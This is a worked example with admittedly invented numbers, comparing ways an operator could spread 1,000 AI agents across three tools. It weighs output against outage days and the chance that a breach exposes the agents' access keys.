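Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents that each do ten tasks a day. Tool A completes 95% of tasks, B 93% and C 92%. Each tool is down on 1% of days and has a 5% chance per year of a breach in which thieves copy the access keys of every agent that has an account with that tool. All these failures are independent, and the numbers are invented.

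The operator compares five arrangements. In the arrangement with a substitute, B gets 2% of the tasks as a daily test, holds keys for all the agents, and successfully takes over in 95% of A's outages.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed on a day without outages | Days per year when at least half the work stops | Yearly chance that thieves get at least half the agents' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A | 9,500 | 3.65 | 5% |
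| A, with B as a tested substitute | 9,496 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 40% limit (400 on A, 400 on B, 200 on C) | 9,360 | 0.11 | 0.7% |
| A third of the agents on each tool | 9,333 | 0.11 | 0.7% |
| New random draw for every task | 9,333 | 0.11 | 14% |

The substitute is the best choice for outages. It reduces output by four tasks a day, or about 1,500 a year, but saves more than 30,000 a year by keeping the agents working when A is down. The 40% limit prevents slightly more of the very bad days but reduces output by 140 tasks a day. It doesn't reduce the average amount of work lost to outages, so the agents complete about 14,000 fewer tasks for each very bad day it prevents. That is worthwhile only if stopping all the agents at once does a great deal of harm beyond the work lost that day.

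Adding the substitute, B, doubles the chance of a mass theft because a second company holds everyone's keys. The operator can avoid most of this added risk by testing B with dummy accounts and creating real keys only when A fails, which brings the chance back to about 5% a year.

If that is still too high, the 40% limit reduces it to 0.7%, but few operators would want to lose 140 tasks a day by applying it to all 1,000 agents. If only 100 of the agents can make payments, the operator could divide just those between the three tools in the same proportions and leave the other 900 on A. This would lose 14 tasks a day, and a breach at one tool would expose at most 40 of the agents that handle money.
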